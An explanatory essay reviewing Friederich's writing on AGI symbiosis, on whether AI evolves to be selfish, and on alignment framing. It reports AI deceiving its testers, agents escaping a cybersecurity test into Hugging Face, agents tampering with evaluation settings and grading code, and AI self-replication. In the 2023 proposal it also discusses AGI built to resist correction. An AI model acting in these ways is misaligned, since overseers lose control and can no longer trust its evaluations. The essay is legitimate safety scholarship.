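Friederich proposes developing AGI as an "intergenerational social project". Society would integrate the systems permanently, without tying them to the interests of particular people. The systems would need some goals and preferences of their own to resist takeover and to make sure that newer systems resist it too. Humans would broadly accommodate these goals, and the systems would contribute to human welfare in return. Friederich calls this exchange symbiosis.

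Nobody can predict exactly what the systems would prefer. Friederich's examples, which he offers as arbitrary, are that they might want people to live in big cities or outside them, or might favour certain market rules or kinds of art. In a symbiosis, people would freely go along with such preferences because they benefit from the arrangement. If the systems forcibly imposed preferences that were badly at odds with human welfare, that would be catastrophic misalignment.

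Existing institutions give a rough idea of how this might look. Academia has its own norms, such as organised scepticism and the sharing of results, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942. These norms partly protect research from powerful people who want it to serve their own aims. Friederich thinks that AGI with updated versions of these norms, plus respect for human rights, would probably turn out better than AGI that serves particular people.

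Energy systems are the model for how AGI could be owned. Everyone depends on them, but some countries run them publicly and others privately, and neither approach is clearly better. Like utilities, AGI companies could stay private and profitable under heavy regulation, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

The last model is a constitutional court, or more precisely a constitution and the machinery that upholds it, since AGI would strongly affect who has power. The AGI infrastructure can't do much to protect human rights if it is open to societies that don't respect them. But societies that are shut out will build their own AGI without any oversight, and may use it to attack the democracies. Friederich suggests that democracies could avoid this dilemma if they develop AGI first, avoid catastrophic misalignment, set AGI up as a social project and enjoy very fast economic growth. They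 could then make participation conditional on democracy and human rights.

The problem with all of these models is that universities, power companies and courts consist of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which was not a response to Friederich, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they need humans to function. Once AI can replace people in nearly every role, that reason disappears, and humans could lose their influence without any coup or rebellion. If they are right, we can learn little about an institution that runs without humans from the good record of human institutions.

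It also raises the question of what humans would contribute to the symbiosis. A bee and a flower each provide something the other needs, but a superintelligent system that can do its own research and run its own factories might not need much from us. A reader made almost this objection when Friederich posted the paper on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. The reader argued that such a system would eventually find better ways to achieve its goals without humans, so avoiding catastrophe for a while would not be enough. If so, symbiosis has a lasting state risk of its own. Friederich replied that they were "actually very sympathetic" to the reader's remarks, and didn't try to rebut them.

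### Is symbiosis just alignment in a wider sense?

The same reader suspected that symbiosis might be a broader kind of alignment. Friederich anticipated this, and grants that people who use "alignment" broadly may call a symbiotic arrangement aligned. But they think the word suggests that one side gives the orders and the other has no independent goals, which is the opposite of what they propose. They also avoid the common term "value alignment" because they find it more useful to talk about rights and laws than about values.

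That answer is fair as far as the word goes, because an AGI that obeys its operators differs from one that doesn't, whatever we call them. But Friederich still faces the hardest part of the alignment problem, which is giving a very capable system the goals you meant to give it. Symbiotic AGI has to care about human rights, human welfare and its own independence from power-seekers, in the right proportions, and nobody can rely on its obedience if it gets them wrong. Friederich admits that intent alignment is a far clearer target and might therefore be more feasible.

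Somebody also has to choose the goals. Friederich proposes rights and academic norms as a starting point, but no procedure for interpreting them when they conflict or for deciding who gets a vote. If a company or government trains the first symbiotic AGI, its staff will never command the finished system, but they may be able to give it their own preferences, which could persist for generations. Some of the concentrated power that worries Friederich would then move from the people who run the AGI to the people who design it. Public control over the design would help, but it would need protection from the same power-seekers the AGI is supposed to resist.

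A related difficulty is correcting mistakes in an AGI's goals. An AGI that resists takeover has to tell a would-be dictator from an elected government that wants to fix a mistake, since both may try to change its goals over its objections. A democracy can get around a constitutional court's objections because judges retire and a large enough majority can often amend the constitution. Friederich describes no equivalent for AGI, but does warn that fundamentally changing AGI's character may be impossible once it exists, because copies may spread quickly. Friederich uses this as a reason not to build obedient AGI first and convert it later, but it is at least as good a reason to worry about building a disobedient AGI with slightly wrong goals.

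On the other side, Friederich argues that if developers deploy only systems that seem perfectly aligned, a system with other goals has a reason to hide them. If developers openly accept some independent goals, it has less to hide. He compares this to a finding that children in punitive schools lie more. The forum reader replied that you can know a system isn't fully aligned without knowing how far from aligned it is. This seems right. Developers would also still refuse to deploy a system whose goals they thought were catastrophic, so the systems with the most dangerous goals would still have a reason to lie about them.

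Friederich also hopes that symbiosis might come about by accident. Developers may fail to align their systems but avoid catastrophe, and end up with systems that refuse to be controlled. Humans would then have little choice but to come to an arrangement with them. That could happen, but it is optimistic to assume that the failure would be mild.

### Fast or slow?

The strategy for democracies begins with developing AGI, "preferably faster" than undemocratic rivals. This is hard to reconcile with Friederich's view that racing is one of the main drivers of catastrophic misalignment, perhaps the biggest. He argues that developers who fear less careful competitors will cut corners on safety.

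Friederich sees the conflict and makes the advice depend on which risk is larger. If it is misalignment, trying to be fast is very dangerous, and governments should slow or pause development while researchers work on safety. If it is the abuse of aligned AGI, democracies should start regulating companies now so that AGI eventually becomes a symbiotic project. Friederich doesn't say which risk is larger, but even the second case supports early regulation much more than speed. The paper also opens by describing misalignment as perhaps the largest catastrophic risk of the next few decades, which suggests that the first case applies.

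By the time of the forum post, Friederich had moved in that direction too. In a short note above the text, they wrote that since finishing it they had come to think that AGI development may have to be "slowed radically" for the transition to turn out well. They didn't give their reasons in the note. A radical slowdown is compatible with the goal of symbiosis, but it is difficult to combine with the plan to get there first.

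*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025), a later paper on ethics, gives a reason to distrust that plan. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls us "complexly clueless" when we have good reasons to expect an action's unforeseeable effects to be better than the alternative's, good reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves worries that this undermines ordinary charity, and suggests choosing actions for their long-term effects from the start. Friederich argues that choosing actions this way can make the problem worse. Researchers can study whether handing out malaria nets has had bad side effects, but attempts to shape the distant future have no comparable track record and tend to work through several causal paths with opposing effects. For example, research on cooling the planet with aerosols might lead to a usable technology but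 also weaken the will to cut emissions.

Another of Friederich's examples is trying to make AI safer by staying at the forefront and outcompeting less careful developers. This could backfire, they write, if AGI then arrives before anyone has a robust and widely accepted way to prevent catastrophic misalignment. The example fits the first step of the 2023 strategy almost exactly.

On this view, slowing down isn't obviously safe either. A radical slowdown would face the difficulties Friederich raised against a ban, since someone would have to decide which research to slow, enforce the decision and persuade other countries to do the same.

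## What has Friederich argued about AI since 2023?

In 2023 Friederich worried mainly about AI that obeys the wrong people. The next paper, written with Maarten Boudry and published online by *Philosophical Studies* in September 2024, is about AI that acts in its own interest. In *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post about the paper, Boudry (2025) writes that Friederich is much more worried about AI than Boudry is, and that they had spent years trying to persuade each other.

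### Will evolution make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI evolves, so people shouldn't be reassured by the idea that it doesn't. Some AI researchers, such as Yann LeCun, do find that idea reassuring. They reason that animals cling to life and fight over resources because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and that a machine designed by engineers has no such history.

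Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. This doesn't require DNA, and AI models also differ, companies build on the successful ones, and new versions keep many features of the old. Hendrycks adds that competition will push companies and governments to hand over more decisions to whichever systems work best, and that these systems will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Animals can evolve to help relatives, or partners who return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that AI far more capable than humans would have either reason to help us.

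In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but object that the conditions don't determine which traits spread. As a made-up example, suppose 1 in 100 systems is aggressive, and aggressive systems leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. After 100 generations, over 99% of systems are aggressive. If developers instead dislike aggression, so that aggressive systems leave 10% fewer copies, Lewontin's conditions still hold, but fewer than one in three million systems are aggressive after 100 generations.

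Hendrycks's argument therefore requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that this difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions apply, but say it is decisive for whether AI will turn out selfish.

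They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces" to describe how far AI is from the blind kind. Each evolving population is a point in a space whose axes measure how Darwinian the population is in various respects. One axis is how faithfully individuals are copied, and another is whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they spread but don't mutate. Empires are another because they grow and collapse without clear offspring.

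AI development is fairly different from typical biological evolution too. Animals inherit their traits from one or two parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from all their competitors, so AI systems have no clear family tree. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for many small changes to add up. Most importantly, they can use foresight to choose which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more, because even if every change were random, people would still be selecting the results with a goal in mind.

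### Breeding, markets and deception

Their main example is dogs. Breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and most dogs are now friendly. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard AI was thoroughly domesticated when the paper came out. For example, GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and reproduced.

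Boudry and Friederich argue that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer, in response to the worry that it will keep AI companies from being careful breeders. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power, which the two had already defended together, became one of the safest sources per unit of energy.

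The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks, because passengers die in plane crashes and so have a strong reason to avoid careless airlines, whereas someone who buys an AI agent because it gets results may not be the person it harms. Regulation could fix this, but Boudry and Friederich note that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, because general-purpose AI can go wrong in many more ways and engineers understand it less well. They answer that neither problem makes selection blind. Breeders selected crops for millennia without knowing any genetics, although the crops sometimes turned poisonous.

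The more serious objection is that AI could deceive its breeders. Unlike a wolf, a system with situational awareness, which understands what it is and how people train and test it, might work out what its breeders want and pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich respond that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A properly Darwinian explanation would need many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

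The reply works well as long as selfishness doesn't make a system seem much more useful. Suppose developers discard any system they catch with a hidden selfish streak, but copy the ones they miss 10% more often because the streak makes them seem more useful. The trait then spreads only if developers catch fewer than about 9% of the selfish systems in each generation. If they copied the missed systems twice as often, they would have to catch at least half to stop the trait from spreading.

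Many AI safety researchers think that staying in existence and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them even if nobody selected for this. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside this argument, known as instrumental convergence, so their paper rebuts only a less well-known argument for selfish AI. Boudry separately calls the instrumental convergence argument weak and speculative, but the joint paper does not.

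The paper also does not claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI for killing, as people have bred dogs for fighting, and such AI would be domesticated in the technical sense because humans control its reproduction.

Friederich and Boudry agree with Hendrycks that blind selection would take over if AI went feral, copying itself without human supervision, and the copies varied and competed for computing power and money. The survivors might seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry says they "met halfway", with Friederich becoming less worried about evolution producing selfish AI, though not about other disasters, and Boudry beginning to take the evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

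### Objections from evolutionary biologists

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the three researchers think the boundary is much less secure.

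One reason Müller and colleagues give is that nobody controls all the copying. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objection that when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can cheaply copy and modify it. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at hacking. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than husbandry.

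Boudry, writing only for himself, replied in May 2026, and *Quillette* published a version titled *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argues that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and breeds without any central plan, and their varied preferences led to very different kinds of dogs. He accepts that a hacker who breeds AI for attacks may do great harm, but he attributes that harm to the hacker's intentions.

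That is right about the hacker but less convincing about the platform, which may get traits that nobody wanted. If people keep whichever chatbot holds their attention longest, they may end up with a manipulative one without having chosen manipulation. Darwin called this "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. The joint paper mentions the category but makes little use of it.

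The other objection is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which helps it escape, whereas farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that help neither escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control on reproduction will favour whatever gets around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The three authors therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

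Boudry replies that being able to do something is different from having a motive to do it. Chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program that improves can still only play chess, whereas a better coding agent is also better at breaking into computers. His point about motive still holds, so the dispute is again largely about instrumental convergence.

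They also disagree about how close current research is to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry points out that its success depends on two sets of programming tests that humans chose. In Tierra, an older experiment, small programs competed for memory and processing time without any such test, and parasites evolved.

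If AI did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI hunting the feral kind. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits in a footnote that humans wiped out many large animals, but thinks this was different because those animals had no clever defenders. His guess is reasonable for weak feral systems but much less informative about feral systems that are as capable as the tame ones.

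PNAS then published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism with a reply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They concede that these abilities did not evolve, but say that they make an ecosystem possible.

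Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, repeats that dog breeders, too, could judge only behaviour and appearance. He also argues that language models merely imitate deception, because their future spread doesn't depend on whether they fool anyone. That seems too strong, since a model that fools its testers may be the one the company releases. Still, Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two sides are closer on policy than on theory. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

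### Do humans still control AI's reproduction?

In 2024, it was fair to describe AI reproduction as "fully controlled by humans." By late 2026, that description needs qualifying because AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, though people still decide which models to train and release.

This matters less than it might seem if AI only proposes the changes, because on Boudry and Friederich's account the important thing is who selects among them. It matters a lot if AI also writes the tests, runs them and reports the results, because the humans may then be approving a choice they can't check.

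In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of Boudry's readers took this as proof that AI had gone feral, or nearly so. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The episode is better evidence that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since breaking out is not the same as reproducing. A related incident is more awkward for the breeding analogy. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also got into the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A breeder of AI uses tests to decide what to keep, so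 agents that tamper with tests can interfere with their own selection in a way that dogs cannot.

Boudry and Friederich considered AI that designs its own successors. They thought such evolution would be at least as far from blind as selective breeding by humans, because an intelligent system would plan it. They added that this also holds in benign cases, such as the symbiosis that Friederich proposed in 2023. The argument is sound, but it only rules out blind selection as the cause of trouble. A system that plans its successors will design them for whatever it values, and if its values are bad, its foresight makes things worse.

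### Is alignment a problem that someone can solve?

Friederich's other main AI paper since 2023 is *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), written with the philosopher Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and published in the February issue of *Mind & Language*. People who fear that AI will take control often say that we must "solve the alignment problem" first. Friederich and Dung argue that such talk often assumes one or more of five claims, each of which may be false: that alignment is binary, a natural kind, mainly a technical and scientific problem, realistically achievable, or clearly operationalizable.

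The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a definite technical goal, and its scientists knew when they had reached it. The same might not be true of AI alignment.

Existing AI models are hard to classify as simply aligned or not, because they mostly do what people ask in familiar situations but can go badly wrong in strange ones. *Types and degrees of alignment*, a text from the online discussion of AI safety, treats this behavior as one of several kinds of alignment and says that clever prompts can still break it. If alignment comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much is enough, and the answer will depend on what the system can do.

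A natural kind is a grouping that exists whether or not anyone finds it convenient. Gold is a natural kind because all gold has the same atomic structure, which explains its other properties, whereas the name "jade" covers two different minerals. "Alignment" could be like jade. A system might follow instructions, tell the truth and accept correction for three unrelated reasons, and a method that secures one of these might do nothing for the others. In a separate preprint, though, Dung finds at least some strands of experimental alignment research unified and distinctive enough for philosophers of science to study fruitfully.

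Even perfect engineering would not settle whose wishes an AI should follow. Friederich had already argued in 2023 that AI that does what its operators want could help a dictator. One reader commenting on *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the technical meaning of "solving alignment" but calls it "arguably useless" because it usually leaves out whom the AI is aligned to.

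It may also be impossible in practice. Current methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. Nothing guarantees that researchers will find a replacement for human judgement before they build systems that need one.

Operationalizing alignment means turning it into something people can measure. But a system may behave well in a test either because it has good goals or because it recognises the test. Friederich and Jonathan Symons had found a similar gap in the rules for sustainable investment.

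Friederich and Dung conclude that framing alignment as a technical problem with a recognisable solution may bias public debate and decisions towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. Under this framing, a company can promise to solve alignment on the way to more capable AI, then treat the solution as permission to deploy. The post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, for example, calls the alignment of superhuman systems a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study properly as models get more advanced, which makes building more advanced models part of the safety plan.

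But the same post says that the world is not on track and calls for far more work on safety. Alignment researchers could reply that a clear, difficult goal makes the lack of progress visible. If alignment is vague and a matter of degree, a company can always say that its latest model is aligned enough. The binary view can even favour stopping AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, wants development halted because he thinks humanity has to get alignment right on the first serious try and isn't close to doing so.

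This reply is strong against the charge that all five assumptions encourage haste, because most of the haste seems to come from the belief that alignment is achievable soon. Researchers can also give up all five and still think that better training methods and tests reduce the danger. Friederich and Dung's claim is easiest to defend as a warning about what governments and companies may infer from the word "solve".

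The paper also casts doubt on Friederich's 2023 concession that intent alignment was a clearer target than symbiosis. If alignment may not be clearly operationalizable, symbiosis is at less of a disadvantage, but it is no easier to define or test.

### Academic norms and a warning in the press

The 2023 paper suggested giving AI something like the norms of academia. In more recent work with Symons, Friederich asks how those norms should develop if AI becomes superhuman in more respects. One such norm, organised scepticism, relies on researchers checking each other's work, which becomes difficult if an AI produces results none of them can follow.

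Friederich also raised the worry about AI in a press interview headlined "KI könnte schleichend die Macht übernehmen" ("AI could stealthily take over"). *Schleichend* means creeping, and the headline suggests a loss of control that people might not notice as it happens. That is closer to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe than to a population of feral machines.
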